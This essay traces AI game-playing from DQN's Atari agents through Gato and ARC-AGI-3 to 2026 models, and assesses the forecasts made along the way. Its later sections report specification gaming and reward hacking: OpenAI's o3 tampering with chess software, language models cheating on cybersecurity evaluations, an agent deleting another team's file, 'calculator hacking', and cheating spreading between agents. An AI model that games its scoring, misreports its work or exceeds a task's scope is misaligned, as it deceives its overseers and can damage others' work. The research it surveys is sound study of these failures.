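Researchers trained a fresh copy of DQN, Rainbow, Agent57 and EfficientZero for each Atari game, so a copy trained on Pong had not learned to play Breakout. People still described such agents as steps toward general intelligence, but "general" can mean several things. The weakest claim is that one learning program can master many games if researchers retrain it for each one. A stronger claim is that one trained agent, with a single set of network weights, can play many games. The strongest is that an agent can cope with a game it was not trained on.

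Atari scores are direct evidence only for the claim about retraining, which Agent57 had largely established by 2020. DQN's creators mostly kept to that claim. In their 2015 *Nature* paper, Mnih and colleagues wrote that they wanted a single algorithm that could develop many kinds of competence, and called this a central goal of general AI. Kumaran and Hassabis looked further ahead that year and imagined a user asking the Google app to plan a backpacking trip through Europe. They gave no date, and nothing in DQN's results showed how a program that needed 38 days of practice per game would become able to plan such a trip.

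### The Frostbite challenge

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), by the cognitive scientists Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman and colleagues, used the Atari game Frostbite to show what DQN lacked. The player builds an igloo by jumping between drifting ice floes, gaining a block for each new floe touched, and must then get inside before freezing. DQN had scored only 6% of the human baseline. Improved versions had nearly matched that baseline by the time of the paper, but they still needed hundreds of hours of play, while a person understands the basics of the game within minutes.

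The harder part of their challenge was changing the goal. Someone who knows Frostbite can try to finish with the lowest possible score, die as quickly as possible, or beat a friend by the narrowest margin. DQN can't, because its Q-values estimate only how many future points each action will bring. It has no separate model of how the ice floes behave that it could use for another goal, so it has to be retrained for each new one. Higher Atari scores couldn't show that an agent had overcome this limitation, and none of the record-setting agents was designed to overcome it.

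Researchers also changed the games. For *Schema Networks* (2017), Ken Kansky and colleagues at the AI company Vicarious trained A3C on their own version of Breakout, then moved the paddle slightly up the screen. Without further training, A3C averaged about 0.6 points. Their program, which learns rules about how objects affect each other, averaged about 41. It had an advantage because it received a list of the objects while A3C received only pixels, but A3C still averaged only about 11 when they gave it the objects too.

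Many Atari games have switches for different modes and difficulty levels, which allow a similar test. Farebrother, Machado and Bowling, in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN* (2018), trained DQN in one mode of a game and tested it in others. DQN often did very badly, even where a person would hardly notice the change. Standard methods for keeping a network from fitting its training data too closely helped somewhat.

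Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of deep learning, cited the altered Breakout in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (January 2018). He argued that DeepMind's agent, famous for tunnelling through the wall, had no concept of a tunnel or a wall. A month later Alex Irpan, who worked on reinforcement learning at Google, published the essay *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*. He noted that Rainbow needed about 83 hours of play to reach the median human score. When people asked whether reinforcement learning could solve their problem, he told them it couldn't, and he thought this answer was right at least 70% of the time.

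These criticisms accurately described the agents of 2018, but it is less clear how much they implied about later systems. An agent that always trains with the paddle in the same place isn't trained to handle a change in its position. Its failure could be due to a limit of neural networks, as Marcus thought, or just to narrow training, and the altered games couldn't show which. The obvious way to find out was to train one network on much more varied material.

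### One network for many games

DeepMind did this in May 2022 with Gato, which Reed and colleagues described in *A Generalist Agent*. Gato is a transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models, with about 1.2 billion weights. DeepMind converted text, images, game screens, button presses and robot movements into sequences of numbers called tokens, and trained Gato to predict the next token across 604 tasks. To play a game, Gato predicts what an expert would do next. It uses the same weights to caption pictures, chat, stack blocks with a robot arm and match the human baseline on 23 Atari games.

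Google researchers published a similar result the same month in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*. Lee, Nachum and colleagues trained a network on recordings of DQN agents learning to play 41 games. The recordings included a lot of bad play, so they trained it to predict the total score that would follow as well as the next action. During testing, the network favoured actions associated with high totals. It played at close to human level overall, using one set of weights for all the games.

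These results supported the claim that one agent can play many games, with two large reservations. The networks learned by copying specialist agents, each already trained on one game, and they needed further training to play new games. Lee and colleagues held back five games and trained the network on a small amount of data from each before testing it. Gato also scored below the human baseline on many games where Agent57 had exceeded it two years earlier. Nando de Freitas, one of Gato's creators, nevertheless tweeted that "The Game is Over!" and that the remaining work was mostly a matter of scale, but Marcus disagreed.

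Ten years after DQN, training one set of weights to play many Atari games by trial and error was still a difficult research problem. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) compares ScaleZero, a single agent for 26 games, with 26 separately trained copies of an older agent, UniZero. It treats the specialists as a demanding upper bound, because UniZero's scores fell severely when one copy had to learn all the games. It also notes that there were still no standard results for comparison with a single agent that learns the whole suite by trial and error.

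### From text and images to Atari

The systems that made the most progress on unfamiliar games learned mainly from text and images. A large language model first learns to predict text, and a vision-language model also takes images as input. A vision-language model can recognize a key and a locked door in a screenshot and infer that the key probably opens the door, before it has earned any points. It can also accept a new goal written in words, which DQN could not.

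*Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on the seven games that Bellemare and colleagues had put in their hardest group in 2016. Without any training on the task, GPT-4o matched or beat Rainbow agents that had trained for hundreds of thousands of steps in Freeway, Gravitar and Solaris. In Gravitar it identified its ship and an enemy, worked out that it should fire, and immediately scored 250 points. Its plans were roughly right, but it often pressed the wrong buttons when trying to carry them out, which is almost the reverse of DQN's problem.

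Newer models still had this weakness in early 2026. *AtariBench* (2026) compares models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 Atari games, with ten 30-second runs per game. For 16 of the games, it also tests agents trained on that game alone with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and these agents came first on 14. This is good evidence that general models were still poor at fast control, though the results may not apply to GPT-6 and other models released since September.

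A language model takes too long over each decision to react to a moving ball, but it can write a program that reacts at every frame. *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization* (2025) has a language model write Python programs that play Atari games, then revise them based on how they perform. The programs were competitive with deep reinforcement learning and needed far less play. In *Learning Beyond Gradients* (Weng, 2026), a coding agent (a language model that can run and edit code) improves its programs using scores, logs, tests and replays. *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (2026) describes Weng's results as competitive with PPO.

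In *Code to Control* (2026), programs written this way beat PPO on all six Atari games tested, using a total of 120 calls to the language model and 487,000 tokens. But PPO trained for only 100,000 steps, and it normally gets millions, so the programs won at learning quickly and might not beat a fully trained agent. The revisions also sometimes made a program worse.

*Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (2026) compares writing programs with adjusting a network's weights. Training a small network further on a single game improved it only modestly, while a model that watched a few of its own attempts and rewrote its playing program improved much more. The programs improved more in all five categories of games tested, and still had the advantage on average when both approaches used the same underlying model.

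This arrangement looks a lot like DQN's. A general system produces a specialist for each game, and the specialist is useless at any other. But the general system is now a language model, which draws on prior knowledge and needs a few attempts instead of 38 days. Atari is a poor test of how a language model handles unfamiliar tasks, though, because the model was probably trained on many descriptions of these games from the internet.

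### Pokémon and Slay the Spire

Longer commercial games test whether a model can keep track of a plan for many hours. A model's results depend on the harness, the software that connects it to the game. A harness may pass on only screenshots, or it may add maps, notes and a list of legal moves.

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI forecasting on the blog Planned Obsolescence, made two forecasts about games for the end of the year. She gave an 80% chance that an AI would play Pokémon, or a similarly difficult game, at least as well as a typical ten-year-old, without being trained specifically for it and with no more help from its harness than the existing project Claude Plays Pokemon provided. She gave about a 20% chance that an AI would win Slay the Spire 2, a card-based strategy game that had not yet come out, as often as a top player. The AI could have time to practise but could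 not have learned from guides to the game.

Cotra reviewed both in August, in a second post on Planned Obsolescence (2026). Claude Opus 4.7 had finished Pokémon Red in May after about 112,000 steps over months. In June, Claude Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours, which she thought was not far from the time a ten-year-old would need. She counted the forecast as met. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol also finished FireRed, with a harness that gave it only the screen image.

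Cotra thought it was fairest to compare the computation each player used, and by that measure Claude did much better than the child. She put a child's brain at about 10^15 operations per second and a leading model at about 4 × 10^11 per token. On those figures, 50 hours of a child's brain activity equals about 450 million tokens. But the comparison leaves out everything the model learned beforehand, including whatever it had read about Pokémon, a series with thirty years of published walkthroughs. Finishing Pokémon shows that a model can pursue a goal for a long time, but it is much weaker evidence that the model can learn an unfamiliar game.

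Slay the Spire 2 is a better test of that, and Cotra chose it over the original game partly because there would be less to memorize. In August she counted this forecast as unmet. Agents in the Agentic STS project had won six of ten runs at the lowest difficulty but none of 21 runs two levels higher, even with a harness built for the game. OpenAI mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol, working through the company's coding agent Codex, won one randomized daily challenge. The game came out after the model's training data ended. One win shows that the model can play a new commercial game competently, but the forecast was about a win rate.

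Her standard had also changed between January and August, from a "top player" to a top player who has been playing for 50 hours. The later standard is easier to match, so anyone who grades the forecast in January 2027 will need to say which version they are using.

### Games no model had seen

ARC-AGI-3 is the most direct test of the claim about unseen games. The ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark as a set of new, abstract, turn-based games. A player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured squares and a set of allowed actions, but is not told the rules or the goal. It has to experiment to find out what its actions do, what counts as winning and how to win.

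The scoring rewards players for learning from few actions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, tried the games first. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. A score of 100% means completing every level of every game in no more actions than the baseline. This standard is strict because people who gave up on a level don't count toward its baseline. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score about 48%.

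The best verified score on ARC-AGI-3 at launch was 0.51%, according to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026). ARC Prize's later comparison, *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, reported scores of 0.43% and 0.18% respectively. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July, while OpenAI's models were solving open problems in mathematics. The Algorithmic Bridge's sceptical essay *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called the figure "scandalous".

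OpenAI blamed much of the low score on the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again at each move from only its past moves and some brief notes. The harness also cut off the oldest part of the history when it grew too long. OpenAI reran the public games, keeping the reasoning and summarizing old material instead of deleting it. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize replied that it used one standard setup for everyone to keep the comparison fair.

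ARC Prize now reports two results, one from a standard harness and one from a provider adapter. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, a model in the standard harness carries forward only the notes it writes, while the provider adapter also preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long histories. The scores below are for games that ARC Prize does not publish. The later scores come from ARC Prize's *Results* and from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the results that ARC Prize released on 4 December.

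| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | March | 0.5% | No score |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | No score |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

(ARC Prize's list does not label the harness for Claude Fable 5.2's 97.7%, but the standard score is lower, so it is presumably the adapter.)

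The standard harness column is better for comparing companies' models under equal conditions. The adapter column seems fairer for judging whether an AI system can learn a new game, because human players also remember what they were thinking a minute ago. Neither harness contains anything designed for a particular game. Even under the standard harness, the four newest models in the table score above OpenAI's estimate for the average human, although that estimate may not apply exactly to the unpublished games.

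Results from purpose-built harnesses are weaker evidence of general ability. In July, Zeng and colleagues got about 99% on the public games from Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and 95% from GPT-5.6 Sol. They used Schema, a harness they had built for this kind of puzzle. It has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan. When a game scored below 80, they reran it with a second model or a higher reasoning setting and kept the better score, which raised the reported results. But they did not change the models' weights, so the July models already had much of the ability that became obvious in September.

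GPT-6 Astra did something similar without being told to. In its notes, it reduced each game to a kind of algebra, with symbols for objects, positions and planned moves. With the adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize's researchers had hypothesized that even an AI that solved the games would need far more exploration than a person. They now think that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do.

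The ability also extends beyond the largest models with unlimited computing. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition, which strictly limits computing, with an offline system that scored 72.56%. But many ordinary models still do badly. ARC Prize lists Grok 4.7 at 10% in September and a DeepSeek model at 6% in October.

The games are deterministic and have fixed goals, which limits what they test. They are also turn-based, so they don't require the fast control that vision-language models handled so badly on Atari. Companies could also practise on the public games and similar ones, and the scores can't show how much that helped. ARC Prize had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence, and it still held that view in September.

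### What the forecasts were worth

In a 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues asked about almost exactly this ability. The question was when a program could match a human novice at a randomly chosen computer game, even a hard one, with less than ten minutes of game time to learn it. The program could train on other games first. The 44 respondents gave it an even chance within 12.4 years, or by the autumn of 2028. Grace and colleagues reported that in 2023 a much larger group still gave it at least an even chance within ten years.

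The forecast isn't due yet, but it no longer looks too optimistic. Programs have probably reached the milestone already for turn-based games, since a novice needs several minutes to understand an ARC-AGI-3 game and GPT-6 Astra usually needs fewer actions than a novice. The milestone is also easier to meet because it limits game time but not how long the program may think while the game is paused. A random choice of computer game would include fast three-dimensional shooters and racing games, which the Atari results suggest are the hardest for current systems. But the survey counts a milestone as feasible if a leading laboratory could reach it with a further year of work, so this one may well have been feasible by late 2026, about two years before the forecast date.

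In 2020, the forecasting site Metaculus opened a question on when someone will announce the first "weakly general" AI. To qualify, a single system must pass a kind of Turing test, answer questions that require working out what a pronoun refers to, do well on the mathematics part of the SAT (an American college entrance exam) and learn to explore all 24 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge. It may play the game for at most 100 hours and see only the screen. Its abilities must also be integrated, so that it can, for example, talk about the game while playing it.

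The Atari condition is hard because of its 100-hour limit, which allows 21.6 million frames, about a ninetieth of what the random network distillation agent used in 2018. Language models meanwhile became good at the other three tasks without anyone training them on Atari. The question therefore combines two lines of research that advanced separately, and its answer may depend on whether anyone tests a modern model on a 1984 game. The 30-second runs in *AtariBench* are far too short to show whether a model would find all the rooms. A coding agent that writes and improves its own player seems most likely to meet the condition, but the published tests of such agents don't settle the question either.

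Cotra's forecasts are easier to grade because they had dates, probabilities and conditions on the harness, which most earlier statements about general game playing lacked. She gave the Pokémon forecast an 80% chance and it came true, so its squared error is 0.04. The Slay the Spire 2 forecast will also have an error of 0.04 if nobody meets it by 31 December. If someone does, its error will be 0.64 and the average of the two will be 0.34. Two forecasts can't show much about her skill. Across all five subjects she covered, she judged that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

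### Destination, route and date

The optimists of 2015 were right that a learning system could become general enough to handle new games and plan a trip, but mostly wrong if they expected it to develop from agents like DQN. Better Atari agents never became able to play unseen games. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, had a better idea of how to build a general system. In 2016 he compared intelligence to a cake, in which learning to predict raw data was most of the cake and reinforcement learning was only the cherry. Language models fit this quite well, since companies first train them to predict text and then improve them with reinforcement learning. Gato's creators were also right to train one transformer on all kinds of data, although its thousands of hours of recorded game play turned out to matter much less than ordinary text.

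Lake and colleagues deserve more credit than the rapid rise of Frostbite scores suggests. They argued that people learn games quickly because they build causal models and reuse what they already know. GPT-6 Astra's notes closely resemble such models, and Lake and colleagues had not insisted that programmers must build this ability in by hand. Marcus was right that the Atari agents had learned something shallow. His broader conclusion, that deep learning would need to be combined with symbols and rules, is harder to judge. Today's most successful game-playing agents write programs and symbolic notes, which he could fairly count in his favour. But neural networks trained on more data write them, and his opponents had said such networks would be enough.

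Almost nobody can claim to have been right about the date. Lake, Marcus, de Freitas and DQN's creators gave none, and Irpan's "yet" didn't commit him to one. The survey respondents gave a date more than ten years ahead, which may turn out to be about two years late. That would be much more accurate than their forecast for Atari. They were asked only when it would happen, so they didn't have to predict that it would come from language models.

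## Strategies nobody foresaw, 2013 to 2026

The forecasts described so far covered how well programs would play and when, but not what strategies they would use, which were often the bigger surprise. Some strategies were good play that people had missed or that nobody had taught the agent. Others were specification gaming, also called reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on the stated reward in a way the designers didn't intend.

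### Good play that nobody taught

In Breakout, DQN got a reward for every brick it broke. By 2015 it had learned to knock a hole through one side of the wall and send the ball through it. The ball then bounces between the wall and the top of the screen, breaking bricks, and seldom comes back down to where the agent might miss it. In *Nature*, Mnih and colleagues called this the optimal strategy. Experienced players already knew it, but Demis Hassabis, one of DeepMind's founders, has said that DQN's programmers learned it from their agent.

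Anyone who knew the game well could have predicted the tunnel, and a later result suggests that the strategy comes more from the game than from the learning method. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (*Back to Basics*, 2018) trained a network of almost the same design with an evolution strategy, which does not estimate future points. This method creates 798 slightly altered copies of the network, has each play one game, and averages the 50 that score best. Their best Breakout agent also made a hole at one side and shot the ball through it, although it lost quickly from some starting positions.

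On move 37 of its second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals rarely play so early. Commentators at first wondered whether it was a mistake. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo team, told *Wired* that AlphaGo had put the chance of a human playing that move at one in 10,000. Nobody could have forecast the move itself, but AlphaGo was very likely to make some moves like it, because its training against itself rewarded only winning, whether or not a human would have played the same moves. There was also a precedent in backgammon, where experts had changed some of their opening moves in the 1990s after studying TD-Gammon's.

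Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI built a simulated game of hide-and-seek for *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019). Hiders got a reward when no seeker could see them, seekers got one when they could see a hider, and neither got a reward for using the boxes and ramps. The hiders still learned to build shelters out of boxes. The seekers then learned to climb in using ramps, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps away first.

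The researchers had believed that this would be the last stage. But after about 380 million games, the seekers learned to climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter. This worked because the simulation let an agent move a box while standing on it. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes. Building shelters and using ramps were good strategies that nobody had taught the agents. Riding boxes was closer to specification gaming because it exploited unrealistic physics, though the seekers were still finding the hiders, as the researchers wanted.

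### Points for the wrong thing

The boat-racing game CoastRunners gives points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress around it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that the team had assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race, and had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing. Their agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit three targets just as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent still scored 20% more than human players on average.

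Circling can win because the boat can hit the same targets repeatedly. If the whole course had 40 targets (an invented number), a boat that kept hitting the same three would pass that total on its 14th circle, and it could go on circling until time ran out. DeepMind (2020) described the points for targets as a shaping reward, an extra reward meant to guide an agent toward the goal. Such rewards can change which behaviour is best unless they are "potential-based", which means that every position has a value and the agent earns the value of its new position minus the value of its old one. Without discounting, the gains and losses around a circle then add up to zero, so circling earns nothing.

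Chrabaszcz and colleagues found a stranger case in Q*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid of platforms. One of their agents completed the first level and then jumped around, seemingly at random. The platforms began to blink, the game did not advance to the second level, and the agent collected close to a million points before time ran out. The researchers called this a bug in the game and wrote that they did not know why it happened.

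Another Q*bert agent stopped finishing the level and instead repeatedly jumped off the pyramid when an enemy was next to it. The enemy followed it over the edge, and the points for killing the enemy were enough to earn back the lost life. It is hard to say whether this is specification gaming, because the rules allow it and it raises the score, but nobody would want the game played this way. Whether a strategy counts as gaming depends on what the designers wanted, and for most Atari games the only goal they had specified was to score points.

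### Category and instance

In June 2016, Amodei, Olah and colleagues gave a general warning about reward hacking in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They defined it as a clever, easy solution that formally maximizes the objective but perverts the designer's intent. They expected it to become more common as agents and environments grew more complex, partly because complicated systems have more bugs and so more ways to score without doing the task.

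Amodei and colleagues gave their warning before the boat, the Q*bert bug and the box riding, but they also noted that agents were already exploiting glitches to win video games. Even earlier, in Bellemare and colleagues' 2012 tests of Tennis, the best policy was never to serve. So by 2016 it was already safe to predict that agents would game their rewards.

Knowing about reward hacking did little to help people foresee the next instance of it. Dario Amodei was first author on the June paper and co-wrote OpenAI's account of the boat six months later. He was one of the people who had thought hardest about the problem, yet the team still assumed that the score in a racing game would measure how well the agent raced.

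Some of these strategies were easier to foresee than others. The boat's circling follows from the scoring rule, and anyone who had asked whether a boat could earn points without progressing along the course might have predicted it before training. The same is true of never serving in Tennis. In Space Invaders, Chrabaszcz and colleagues' best agent hit every mothership that crossed the top of the screen. They attributed this kind of behaviour to their decision not to clip rewards, which made valuable targets count for more. But predicting the Q*bert bug would have required knowledge of the game's code that the researchers lacked even after watching the agent exploit it.

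The closest anyone came to predicting a specific case may be a 2016 remark by Amodei and colleagues that a board-game-playing agent "could tamper with the sensor that counts the score". In 2025, the AI safety organization Palisade Research told language models to win at chess against Stockfish, a program they could not beat. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 tampered with the game's software in 88% of its runs and won no games by normal play. An earlier OpenAI model, o1-preview, tried to tamper in 36% of its 123 runs. The 2016 remark described this kind of behaviour well, but only as possible in principle, and gave no date or probability.

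### Does search find whatever the score allows?

A common explanation for all these cases is that training is a search for ways to score points, so it will eventually find any that exist. If this were always true, forecasters would only need to list them.

The Atari results contradict the strong version of the claim, because agents often missed high-scoring strategies. For years, agents learned to stand still in Pitfall!, although its treasures were worth thousands of points each. Chrabaszcz and colleagues' Seaquest agents mostly dived to the bottom and shot left and right until they ran out of oxygen. Only one of the team's three full-length Q*bert runs averaged more than 17,000 points, and that agent triggered the bug in only about a quarter of its test games.

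Language models provide similar evidence. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of loophole, built to study how models learn to cheat. The researchers found it harder than they expected to get models to cheat through reinforcement learning. They suspected that their Qwen 3 models tended not to carry cheating over from one problem to another. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models carried it over much more readily when trained on examples.

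*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested language models in small grid worlds and concluded, more pessimistically, that gaming is a structural consequence of training capable models on imperfect measures. But its explanation also depends on the search failing to find the safe strategy. The models were competent from the start, so they quickly settled on a strategy that earned reward locally before they had discovered the safe one.

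A weaker version of the explanation fits better: training finds ways to score that are close to what the agent already does. This accounts for the boat, which only had to turn in a circle and hit targets it was already hitting, and for the many years in which Pitfall! agents collected no treasure. But it makes forecasting harder, because the forecaster has to know which loopholes exist and how likely the agent is to find them by chance.

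### Did a high score give any warning?

The boat's score gave little reason for suspicion because it was only 20% above human players, while DQN had beaten the human baseline in Breakout more than thirteenfold by playing well. A very high score is a reason to watch the agent play, but it doesn't show whether the agent found a legitimate strategy, such as tunneling through the bricks in Breakout, or exploited a bug.

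In Q*bert, the way the researchers summarized the scores also affected whether the bug was visible. The agent that found the bug averaged 263,242 points over 30 test games, about 25 times DQN's score in 2015. The spread was 433,050 points, larger than the average, which suggests something odd in a few games. But 22 of the 30 games had low scores, so the median would have hidden the bug. In hide-and-seek, each new strategy shifted rewards from one team to the other. From the rewards alone, a researcher could have told that one team had found a new strategy, but not that the strategy was riding on boxes.

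A language model's high score can be partly the result of cheating. Michael Kouremetis of the security company Dreadnode tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating, and that cheating inflated some models' results as much as fivefold.

### How often language models cheat

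Estimates of how often models cheat differ widely, partly because they measure different things. In Kouremetis's baseline test, cheated passes made up 37.1% of all passes and about 15% of all runs. He also gives a "cheat propensity" of 33.0%, which fell to 8.5% when the instructions listed what was prohibited and threatened automatic failure, though instructions of this kind made cheating more common for four models. Two earlier audits had put the rate at 0.3% of all logs and 3.4% of successful runs, so anyone who relied on them would have expected cheating to be a minor problem.

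In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which tested five models on AISI's own cybersecurity tasks. The report counts an action as cheating if it goes outside the task's scope or breaks the task's rules. All five models attempted such actions. According to a Chinese news report, 茄子's *最新安全评估报告* (2026), the rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4. AISI treats its rates as minimums because its monitor may have missed some cases.

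AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less, and concluded that the details of a model's training matter a great deal. This is some evidence against a simple reading of the 2016 warning, in which Amodei and colleagues expected gaming to become more common as agents grew more complex. The higher rate for o3 in the chess test does fit that expectation. By 2026 developers were also trying to train cheating away, and Amodei and colleagues hadn't predicted the effect of doing so.

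Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, covers more models. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports further results from the tracker. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage deleted a large file another team was still using.

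| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Of the three models in this table that also appear in the ARC-AGI-3 results, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 did far better on those games than Grok 4.7, and they cheated much less. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but they give little support to the idea that a high benchmark score is a sign of cheating elsewhere. How often a company's previous model cheated isn't a reliable guide to its next model either. Claude Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Claude Opus 5.5, although the uncertainty is large (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5).

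How often agents cheat alone may also be a poor guide to how often they cheat in a group. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, including agents of a kind that rarely cheated alone. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A forecaster who multiplied the solo rate by the number of agents could therefore predict far too little cheating.

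### Forecasts before training or release

Since 2025 several groups have tried to make checkable numerical forecasts of misbehaviour. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a sample of questions to a model to estimate how risky the worst question in a much larger set would be. When they extrapolated from 900 questions to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That is useful for rare events, but a factor of ten either way is a wide margin, and they had to specify the behaviour beforehand.

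OpenAI tried to forecast how often a new model would misbehave in ordinary use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real conversations with an older model and replaced its last reply with one written by the new model. They used the rate of misbehaviour in these new replies as their forecast. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including forms of dishonesty and forbidden content, and compared the forecasts with real use after release.

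The typical forecast was good. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5 times, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically get a forecast of about 7 or 15. In 13 cases, the rate changed by at least half and the researchers could compare the method with OpenAI's usual tests. The method correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of those cases, and the usual tests did so in seven.

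The worst error was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They blamed most of their large errors on differences between the simulation and the real product, which better engineering might remove.

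They had also predicted that their simulation would beat the simplest forecast, which is that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did better on 11 of the 20 behaviours but not on average. Many of the rates had barely changed, and the simple forecast, like an Atari trend line, works well until something changes. The simulation did better on eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed a lot.

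Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, predicted the onset of cheating during training, which they define as the first step at which at least half of a model's attempts exploit a loophole. They found that models that cheat more at the start don't always reach this onset sooner. In a simplified, invented example, a model that starts out cheating in 2% of attempts, with the odds of cheating multiplied by 1.5 at each step, reaches the onset at step 10. One that starts at 4%, with the odds multiplied by only 1.2, reaches it at step 18.

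Their simulator, SimHack, learns these growth patterns from earlier training runs. For every training problem it tracks the probabilities of a correct solution, a cheat and anything else. At each step it draws a random batch of attempts from those probabilities and then updates them. In simplified form,

new probabilities ∝ α × old probabilities + β

where α strengthens or weakens what the model already tends to do, and β adds new tendencies. Both depend on which attempts the batch happened to contain, so a lucky early cheat can make later ones more likely, including on other problems.

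Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of a small model and used it to predict eight training plans for a model about seven times larger. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, and the predicted and actual order of the plans had a correlation of 0.85. Running each plan five times and using those results as the forecast gave an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67, because onsets vary so much from run to run. They also used the simulator to choose a better order for the training problems, which let a model train for almost twice as long before cheating took over.

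These results are impressive, given how difficult it was to forecast timing for the Atari hold-outs. But Deng and colleagues could practise on many runs with the same loopholes, while forecasters of Montezuma's Revenge had only one first success to predict. Deng and colleagues used two loopholes that they already knew about and could detect automatically, and their method could not have revealed a third. Their larger model had only 4 billion weights.

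OpenAI's simulation can find behaviours that nobody has named, because an automated reviewer can read the replies and look for anything new. Williams and colleagues found that such a review would have caught calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, before that model's release. But they ran this test afterwards, on one fairly common behaviour, and OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. The review also finds strategies by running the finished system and looking at what it does, which is how OpenAI found the circling boat. It doesn't predict them from the reward or the training plan.

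## Jumps in later systems and how well they were forecast

The median Atari score rose fairly steadily, while scores on the hardest games stayed flat for years and then jumped. People who extended the trend were roughly right about the median, but the trend didn't help them predict the jumps. To see whether this pattern is specific to games, we can look at older technologies and then at language models, for which people have recorded many more forecasts.

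### How often progress jumps

AI Impacts searched the history of technology for discontinuities, starting with 21 cases chosen because they seemed likely to contain one, such as nuclear weapons and the cotton gin. It found data on 38 related trends. Twenty of the trends had at least one discontinuity of more than ten years, and 15 had one of more than a century. Many of these discontinuities were doubtful, because the earlier trend was too vague to show what should have come next. AI Impacts found large and clear discontinuities in only 12 trends, and ten events produced all of them.

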